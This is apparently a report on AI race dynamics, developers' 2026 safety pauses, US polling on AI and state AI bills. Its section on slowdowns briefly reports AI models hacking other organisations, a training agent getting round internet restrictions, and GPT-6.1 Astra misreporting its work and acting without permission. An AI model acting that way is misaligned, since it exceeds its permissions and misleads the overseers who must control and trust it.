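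The study's main weakness as a test of whether competition makes developers less careful is that every participant had a rival. Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so nobody knows how often the same people would have chosen unsafe development without one. A follow-up could give some participants a rival and others a fixed target. It could also make a setback hurt both companies, as a serious AI accident might.

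Even a perfect version of the experiment would be weak evidence of how large the effect is in a real company. Participants decided alone, in two minutes, with a few pounds at stake, whereas a frontier developer has a board, customers, regulators and a reputation that outlasts any one release. Researchers can use a laboratory game to find out whether a mechanism exists and to test remedies cheaply before anyone tries them on an industry. Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns this way.

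### Forty-three simulated races

Role-playing games offer less experimental control but more realism. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues helped design one such game, Intelligence Rising, and ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes what they saw.

Teams of players represent the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, and it can do either in secret. A facilitator decides the results. The teams are working toward "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a roll of the dice determines whether it is safe.

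The games often ended with several teams reaching that point on the final turn. Each then rolled separately, and a single unsafe system made the outcome bad for everyone. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader. Governments often tried to negotiate at the last moment but usually ran out of time. In the few games where teams had agreed to slow down or build the technology together, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it was keeping the agreement, and usually at least one was not.

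Company teams also spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players worked on AI risk or were training to. Games tended to go better when governments cooperated, or when the players paused before the most advanced systems and checked that those systems were safe.

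The designers built much of this result into the game, so it is weaker evidence that competition overrides caution than it looks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they set the game up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. They gave each team its own victory conditions and made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, although real progress later matched that pace. The session also had to end, and a team on its last turn has no future business to protect, whereas real companies expect to release another model and deal with the same customers and officials again.

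The evidence also depends on three facilitators, who judged the players' moves, later pooled their recollections, and wrote the paper with a colleague who had led the discussion. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report most patterns as "often" or "usually" without a count. Most of the players came from groups already interested in AI risk. They may have understood the danger better than an average executive, but they may also have acted out the race they had read about.

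Intelligence Rising is more useful for its warnings than as a measure of how companies behave. One warning is that people who sincerely worry about a risk can still take it when the rules reward finishing first. Another is that an agreement drafted near the end of a race is likely to fail.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Frontier developers have published safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they require before going further. Some of these rules depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

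OpenAI set four conditions for making an adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

This clause is nearly the reverse of a conditional commitment, because it lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a single rival is careless. The more frontier developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will be. The third condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, because once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, a second such system may add little to the total risk. Every later developer can make the same argument.

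The clause does restrain OpenAI in two ways. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released something, so a suspicion that others are rushing is not enough. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause. But the 2025 wording may not last, because by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

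Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, explains how the policy worked in early 2025. If a model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons, Anthropic had to better protect the model's code and block dangerous answers. If Anthropic could not do so immediately, it had to find a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

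The third version of the policy, from 2026, makes delay depend on whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If the company is ahead but lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed". The obligation ends when the company either finds such an argument or is no longer ahead.

This resembles the leader in Armstrong's model, which takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. It is an honest description of what a company under competitive pressure can do without falling behind, but it protects least when the race is close. It also leaves a good deal to Anthropic's judgement, since a lead is hard to measure when rivals keep their best models private.

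These clauses show that both companies expected competition to affect their safety decisions and wanted permission to respond to it, but not that either has lowered a safeguard because of it.

### When companies slowed down alone

In an early case, Anthropic briefly delayed a release for safety tests despite competitive pressure. In February 2025, safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae, he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to delay painful.

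The slowdowns of 2026 were longer and followed a run of alarming incidents. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI acted first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons: the company's own incident involving Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, not just before release. The framework therefore gave OpenAI a reason to stop, whatever its rivals were doing.

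The company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run and many other Astra projects stayed on hold after the two weeks. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did some Astra work that met the new security standards. The company gave safety research priority in the move to more secure systems.

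OpenAI said the changes had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research but did not quantify them. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, set no date for restarting the remaining projects. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

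The second pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools. The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access, and that its new requirements slow its releases.

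During that pause OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). According to *Wall Street Journal* details collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more persistent than its predecessor but also more deceptive about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

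OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. Customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business. OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, less than a month earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. It also hoped to train later models from the same base. The two pauses in training set OpenAI back more, because they delayed models it had not yet built.

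On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that, according to Amodei, no incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

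Amodei called the delays in launching models costly but, like OpenAI, gave no figure. Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic. Its shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, had fallen below their offer price the week before the announcement but were up about 10 per cent on the day. A one-day rise can have many causes, and this one does not show how investors would react to a year's delay.

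Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had continued to release models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most powerful lines, so its products were recent when the pause began. The 14-day wait also doesn't stop research, because staff can go on using older models to build the next one.

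### Whether rivals followed

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its larger models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone caught up with Anthropic's best model. Anthropic kept releasing its larger models. Its own delay came two months later, and Amodei presented it as a proactive step rather than a response to OpenAI's withdrawal.

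OpenAI first responded to that delay with a statement from Altman, a few hours after Anthropic's announcement. He called for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports no new pause, only a reminder of the one in September. Because the statement came so soon after the announcement, OpenAI could still have changed its plans later.

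So the two companies slowed down separately, each at a time it chose. This refutes the strongest version of the claim about race dynamics, that no developer can slow down unless its rivals do. No team slowed down on its own in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, although holding back one model in a series is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the final prize.

The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim, that competition limits how far a developer will go alone. The best evidence is that Amodei recommends companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successors, but Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one prevents it from immediately using a new model to build the next generation. The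 slowdowns with a known end also lasted only days or weeks, which a company near the front can survive.

Government pressure makes all these cases harder to interpret. NPR notes that OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the summer the administration had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. A company that expects officials to step in has good reason to show that it can restrain itself. Some apparent resistance to competitive pressure may therefore be a response to government pressure.

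Competition can also push developers towards safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that commercial competition also produces a race to the bottom, and that a company that leads in order to set an example speeds up the whole field.

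He has an interest in his account being true, and he describes other companies' interest more than what they did. But the account is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and many of them worry about the risks. It also implies that a rival's presence is not enough to predict how a developer will behave, since competition for customers may reward speed while competition for staff rewards care.

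### Telling pressure from an excuse

When a company says its rivals leave it no choice, it is claiming that it would act differently if they held back. Outsiders can't observe that directly, but they can check several things that should be true if the claim is true.

The easiest thing to check is how a company handles measures that reduce its lead little or not at all. Reporting an incident or letting in an embedded evaluator barely slows a developer down, so competition is a poor reason to refuse. Anthropic passes this test on embedded evaluators, which it accepted without waiting for anyone else. A company that gave competition as its reason for keeping accidents secret would fail.

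Comparing the dates of safety tests with those of rivals' launches is more revealing. Suppose a company usually tests its models for eight weeks but tested two of them for only three, and both short tests began within days of a rival's launch. If those two models were no simpler or safer than the others, competition is the most likely explanation. If short tests are just as common when no rival has launched anything, the company is shortening them for some other reason, perhaps to impress investors or meet a sales target. Outsiders rarely see when testing began or who shortened it, but an embedded evaluator could.

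How a company behaves when it is ahead is also evidence. In late September, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had a clear advantage among the most capable models, yet Anthropic kept releasing new ones. This is only weak evidence against rivalry as the explanation, because competitors release models so often that a company may reasonably expect its advantage to vanish within weeks.

The summer's government restrictions were almost a natural experiment. With two of Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI had less competition for several weeks. If rivalry drives OpenAI's decisions, it should have used that time to test more thoroughly. But the government was also delaying one of OpenAI's models in the same period, so nobody can separate what OpenAI chose from what officials required.

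A more direct test is to compare what a company recommends for everyone with what it does alone. Anthropic could name the rivals it is worried about and promise to lengthen its wait from 14 days to 60 once they adopted 60 themselves. If they did and Anthropic stayed at 14, rivalry had not been holding it back. If a company refuses to name any conditions, nobody can disprove its claim that rivalry is holding it back. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has the same problem if the company alone decides whether it still has a lead, because it can always say that it has none. Somebody outside the company should make that judgement.

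A developer's attitude to rules that would also bind its rivals is informative too. If competition is all that stops a company from being careful, it should welcome a rule that slows everyone equally. If it opposes the rule, it must have some other reason, such as a belief that the rule is badly designed or that rivals abroad would ignore it. Support is weaker evidence than opposition, since it may be an attempt at regulatory capture.

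## Measuring how divided the public is

Competition between developers and divided public opinion are two explanations for the lack of joint action on AI risk. People cite the same polls about AI as evidence that Americans agree and that they are split. Both readings can be correct, because "divided" has several meanings and each needs its own measure.

### What each measure misses

Suppose a pollster asks the 80 adults in each of four villages whether the government should slow AI down. Answers run from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour).

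| Village | Answer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Split between the extremes | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 3 | 2 |
| Two mild camps | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Large middle | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

The average answer is 3 in every village, even though everyone agrees in one village and the two halves of another give opposite answers. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between an answer and the average, distinguishes those two villages and ranges from 0 to 2 on this scale. But it is 1 both in the village with two mild camps and in the one where three-quarters of people are neutral, so it is best to look at the full set of answers.

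The partisan gap depends on how opinions are distributed between the parties. If everyone who answers 5 in the split village belongs to one party and everyone who answers 1 belongs to the other, the gap is 100 points. If each party has 20 people at each extreme, the gap is zero, although the village is just as divided.

None of these figures measures hostility between the camps, which political scientists call affective polarisation. They often measure it by asking people to rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Two groups can disagree about AI and still get on well, or agree about AI and refuse to support anything the other side proposes. Polls about AI mostly measure opinions of the technology, the companies and the politicians, so they provide little evidence of how the camps feel about one another.

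Pollsters can also measure how much people care about an issue by asking how important it is, or by checking whether people give the same answer months later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of American adults, one in February and March and the other in June and July. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's likely effect on the country and 0.55 for new data centres in their area, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Many people's opinions of AI are therefore still unsettled enough for events or party leaders to change them.

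### The AP-NORC poll

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly. The pace was about right for 27 per cent, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

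Among Democrats, 76 per cent said "too quickly", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans, a gap of 22 points. The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and would be about 4.6 for a party that made up two-fifths of it. The gap is much too large to be due to chance, but the true Republican figure could be slightly below half. The news story's statement that "only about half" of Republicans shared the worry makes the parties sound further apart than they were. Eight people said "too quickly" for each one who said "too slowly", the answer accelerationists would presumably give, so opinion was not gathering at opposite extremes.

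About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Labow found similar support in both parties for these two aims and for promoting innovation, which about half of adults rated as highly important. But Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high importance to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to give it to limiting environmental harm.

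The split over China could matter more to joint action than the 22-point gap over speed. People in the AP-NORC poll could call every aim important, so their answers do not show which they would give up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults taken a week earlier. Most wanted AI development to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Some of the support for slowing down may therefore disappear if China does not slow down too.

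Voters do not see a clear difference between the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than President Trump. AI regulation drew the most "about the same" answers of any policy area, at 24 per cent, and Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to give that answer.

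The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what effect AI would have on the country over ten years, using a five-point scale, which shows the spread of opinion better than a question with three possible answers. With answers scored from 1 ("very negative") to 5 ("very positive") and people who were not sure left out, Democrats averaged 2.5 in the summer (standard deviation 1.1) and Republicans 2.8 (standard deviation 1.2). Supporters of the same party therefore disagreed with one another far more than the average Democrat disagreed with the average Republican.

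### Whether the parties are moving apart

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage of each party's supporters who were more concerned, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

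| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | Republicans 14 points higher |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | Republicans 14 points higher |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | Republicans 13 points higher |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | Republicans 9 points higher |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | Democrats 1 point higher |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | Democrats 7 points higher |

The gap has changed direction. It has grown since 2025 but is still only half as wide as in 2021, when few people talked about AI as a party issue.

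The change since 2023 has come mainly from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while the views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly. This pattern is consistent with AI becoming a party issue. But most of the Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned did not become mainly excited. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Republicans who were equally concerned and excited rose from 31 to 40 per cent, while the share who were mainly excited rose only from 9 to 10 per cent. Enthusiasm was about as rare among Democrats, 9 per cent of whom were mainly excited.

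The same reversal appears in other answers. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years fell from 70 to 68 per cent among Republicans and rose from 58 to 75 per cent among Democrats. Pew Research Center (2026) found a larger swing in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so people were probably judging the administration as much as AI policy.

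The gap between the parties has changed less on questions about what should be done. In the two Annenberg surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77 to 80 per cent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 per cent among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 24 points to 22. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points overall, and by slightly more among Republicans than among Democrats. On data centres, 44 per cent of adults were strongly opposed by the summer and 5 per cent were strongly in favour.

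Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also gives no sign that Republicans are becoming more favourable to the industry. They remained the group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who did fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year, the largest drop of any political group. A partisan gap in general worry about AI is therefore opening, but the evidence that the parties are moving apart on regulation is much weaker.

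### Who is enthusiastic and who is not

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. These are the percentages who expected it to be mainly positive or mainly negative. Most of the others expected an equal mixture or were unsure.

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 22 | 36 |
| Women | 11 | 43 |
| Aged 18–29 | 14 | 48 |
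| Aged 65 and over | 15 | 35 |
| Lower income | 14 | 40 |
| Upper income | 23 | 33 |
| Republicans | 19 | 37 |
| Democrats | 14 | 43 |

Pessimists outnumber optimists in every row of the table. Among the groups that Pew Research Center reports, only Asian Americans were more positive than negative, at 30 per cent to 24 per cent. Income made a larger difference when people considered their own lives. Among people with upper incomes, 34 per cent expected AI to be good for them and 24 per cent expected it to be bad, compared with 17 and 32 per cent among people with lower incomes. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about who will benefit, a question that concerns the present-harms camp more than the power of future models does.

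How much people use AI predicts their expectations better than their party does. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, and 9 per cent expected it to be positive. Among heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day, 29 per cent expected a negative effect and 29 per cent a positive one. On the scale from 1 to 5, non-users averaged 2.1 and heavy users 3.0, a difference more than four times as large as the one between the parties. Heavy users disagreed more than their neutral average suggests, since only 37 per cent of them gave the neutral answer and their standard deviation was 1.2.

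People who already like AI are more likely to use it, so a link between use and approval does not mean that using AI makes people like it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33 to 49 per cent in two years, while attitudes towards AI were becoming more negative. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, but they are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. According to Gallup, the share of this age group who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that in June, for the first time, a majority of them were more concerned than excited.

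Age and sex also need to be considered together. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, 49 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of AI, compared with 57 per cent of men and 63 per cent of men under 55. Reporting only that the young were pessimistic would leave out this last group, which was the most favourable to AI. Women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots, but 68 per cent of women told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 58 per cent of men.

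None of these general questions separates people who doubt AI's capabilities from people who doubt its benefits. People's views also vary by subject. In Annenberg's first survey, 57 per cent of adults in each party expected AI to help medical research. In the second, 6 per cent of all adults expected AI to help personal privacy and 69 per cent expected AI to harm it.

### Choosing between rules in seven countries

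When a survey asks about one policy at a time, people can support every policy. In a conjoint experiment, they choose between packages whose features researchers vary at random to estimate how much each feature matters. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

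Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety against AI harms. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Participants picked one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

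A proposal's aim affected people's choices most. They picked safety proposals about 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 per cent, a difference of 12 points. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. In 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim, which shrinks the 12-point difference. When the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 per cent of the time, which is a clear preference, though about four choices in ten still favoured innovation.

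Some of the choices reflected only weak preferences. Participants picked whichever proposal came first 56 per cent of the time, so position had about as much influence as safety. Safety and innovation appeared equally often in each position, so the order of proposals does not distort the main result. The preference for government is less certain, because it averaged only about 3 points and was 4 points stronger when a topic came second in the survey than when it came first.

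Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI needs regulation. The table shows those answers beside each country's choices.

| Country | Average agreement | Standard deviation | Aim | Who writes the rules | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.00 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 1.47 | Safety | Government | International |
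| United States | 5.40 | 1.59 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | 1.44 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 1.66 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 1.89 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | 1.97 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

Germany and Brazil have almost the same average, but Brazilians disagree with one another more. India has the widest spread, but more than half of its participants failed an attention check, and careless answers would widen the spread. South Africans failed the check least often and were nearly as spread out, so carelessness is not the whole explanation. China's narrow spread may partly reflect reluctance to give extreme answers in an authoritarian state.

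The United States and China, whose co-operation a global agreement would need most, are the two countries where people did not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the leading AI powers are thinking of their country's competitive position. But neither public was hostile to every kind of agreement. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint for the seven countries combined.

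People were more likely to favour safety if they saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, but left–right ideology made no clear difference to their choices. This is compatible with the partisan gap in American polls, because Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions about economics, not by party loyalty. The difference by social position was larger. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison, but it suggests that the people closest to decisions may favour safety less than the public does.

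The experiment is better evidence about people's priorities than about their support for a slowdown, because every proposal was a form of regulation, none mentioned a cost, and participants could not choose a pause. "Safety" could also mean different things to different people. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed Germans and Americans about how companies should adjust AI systems' answers. Safety and accuracy had strong support in both countries, but reducing bias had less, especially in Germany. People who support "safety" therefore may not support everything the present-harms camp wants.

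### Ways to misread a poll

Majorities in both parties can agree even when the partisan gap is wide. The gap in the AP-NORC poll was 22 points, but most people in both parties thought AI was developing too quickly. In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters whether the United States should co-ordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. The gap was similar, at about 20 points, but six in ten Democrats chose co-ordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. A politician could therefore support slower development without opposing most voters in either party, but taking either side on co-ordination would mean opposing most voters in one of them.

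Even that split depends on the wording. In a 2025 Gallup survey about developing AI, only 19 per cent of Republicans chose working independently over working with a large or small group of allies. Respondents may think of China when they read "other countries" but not when they read "allies". More Republicans might therefore support an agreement among allies than a global one, although Gallup asked about developing AI rather than regulating it.

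Polls can make the public look more divided by leaving out a possible answer, such as "neither". In April 2026, Fox News (2026) reported that 51 per cent of voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent the Republicans, which looks like a nearly even split. When AP-NORC let people choose "neither", that was the most common answer.

Surveys can also report similar percentages after asking different questions. In February, Pew Research Center found that 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64 per cent in September. But 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's survey chose one of its three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, 75 per cent chose "too quickly" in Pew's survey, compared with 65 per cent in AP-NORC's. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported a much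 lower figure, 51 per cent, but that was the share who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and people who think so may still welcome its speed.

Worry about AI also does not amount to support for a particular policy. The public favoured caution but had not agreed on who should enforce it. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025), eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In Annenberg's survey a few months later, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to lead and 15 per cent the states, but a third were not sure.

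Polls about specific measures come closer to testing support for a policy. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89 per cent of adults supported compulsory disclosure of safety-test results and 80 per cent supported letting the federal government block a risky system. With majorities this large, the parties are unlikely to be on opposite sides. But people readily agree to a safeguard when the question mentions no drawbacks, so these figures probably overstate the support that would survive a campaign against the measure.

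Poll results also depend on the alternative offered, especially when the pollster wants a particular result. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development, asked voters to choose between moving as fast as possible and a "careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75 per cent of voters in each party chose the careful approach. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 14. Both results are good evidence that few voters want AI companies to operate without restrictions, but neither shows how strict a rule the public would accept.

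A poll meant to guide joint action would name one measure, such as a six-month limit on training larger models, and state its likely downsides. It could tell half the respondents that China had accepted the same limit and the other half that China had refused. It could also ask whether respondents would still support the measure if the opposing political party had proposed it, so that the results would reflect hostility between the parties. The poll would still measure only public opinion, which politicians can ignore when they vote on bills.

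## Checking whether political division stops laws

Most supporters of each American party think AI is developing too quickly, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models. There are four common explanations. Democrats and Republicans may disagree too much to pass anything, in which case votes would probably follow party lines. AI companies and investors may have lobbied against the bills, in which case legislators and governors would probably remove the parts that companies dislike. Politicians who want rules may disagree about whether the federal government or the states should write them, which would split each party. Or voters may care so little about AI that politicians lose nothing by letting a bill fail.

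### Bills that one party decided

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. AI safety groups and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and so might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

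Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out the auditors and the shutdown requirement. It required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Both bills had the same author and went to the same governor, and Democrats had large majorities in the legislature both times, so party division can't explain why one failed and the other became law. The main difference was that the second bill's contents were closer to what the companies wanted, which makes lobbying a better explanation. But Newsom may have sincerely believed his objection to the first bill. After vetoing it, he asked experts for advice, and they recommended transparency rules before he signed SB 53.

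New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assembly member, wrote it, and technology companies and investors opposed it. It requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, agreed to sign it in December 2025 only after weakening it. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that she was trying to turn it into a version of SB 53.

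In Utah, Republican opposition stopped an AI bill sponsored by a Republican, state representative Doug Fiefia. HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee passed it without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, and that four months later Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Defying the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning, though the result does not show that Republicans voted on the issue. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

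### Who should write the rules

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The vote did not split the parties, even though Republicans controlled the Senate and the ban was part of their own bill. Technology companies wanted the ban, but their lobbying failed. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the move to remove it, argued that states had to be able to protect their citizens until Congress did.

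The vote count exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Once the ban was certain to fail, its supporters had no reason to keep voting for it, and even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted to remove it. The vote also did not commit senators to any particular rule. A senator who wanted strict regulation could vote the same way as one who only wanted the federal government to stay out of Tennessee's affairs.

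President Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

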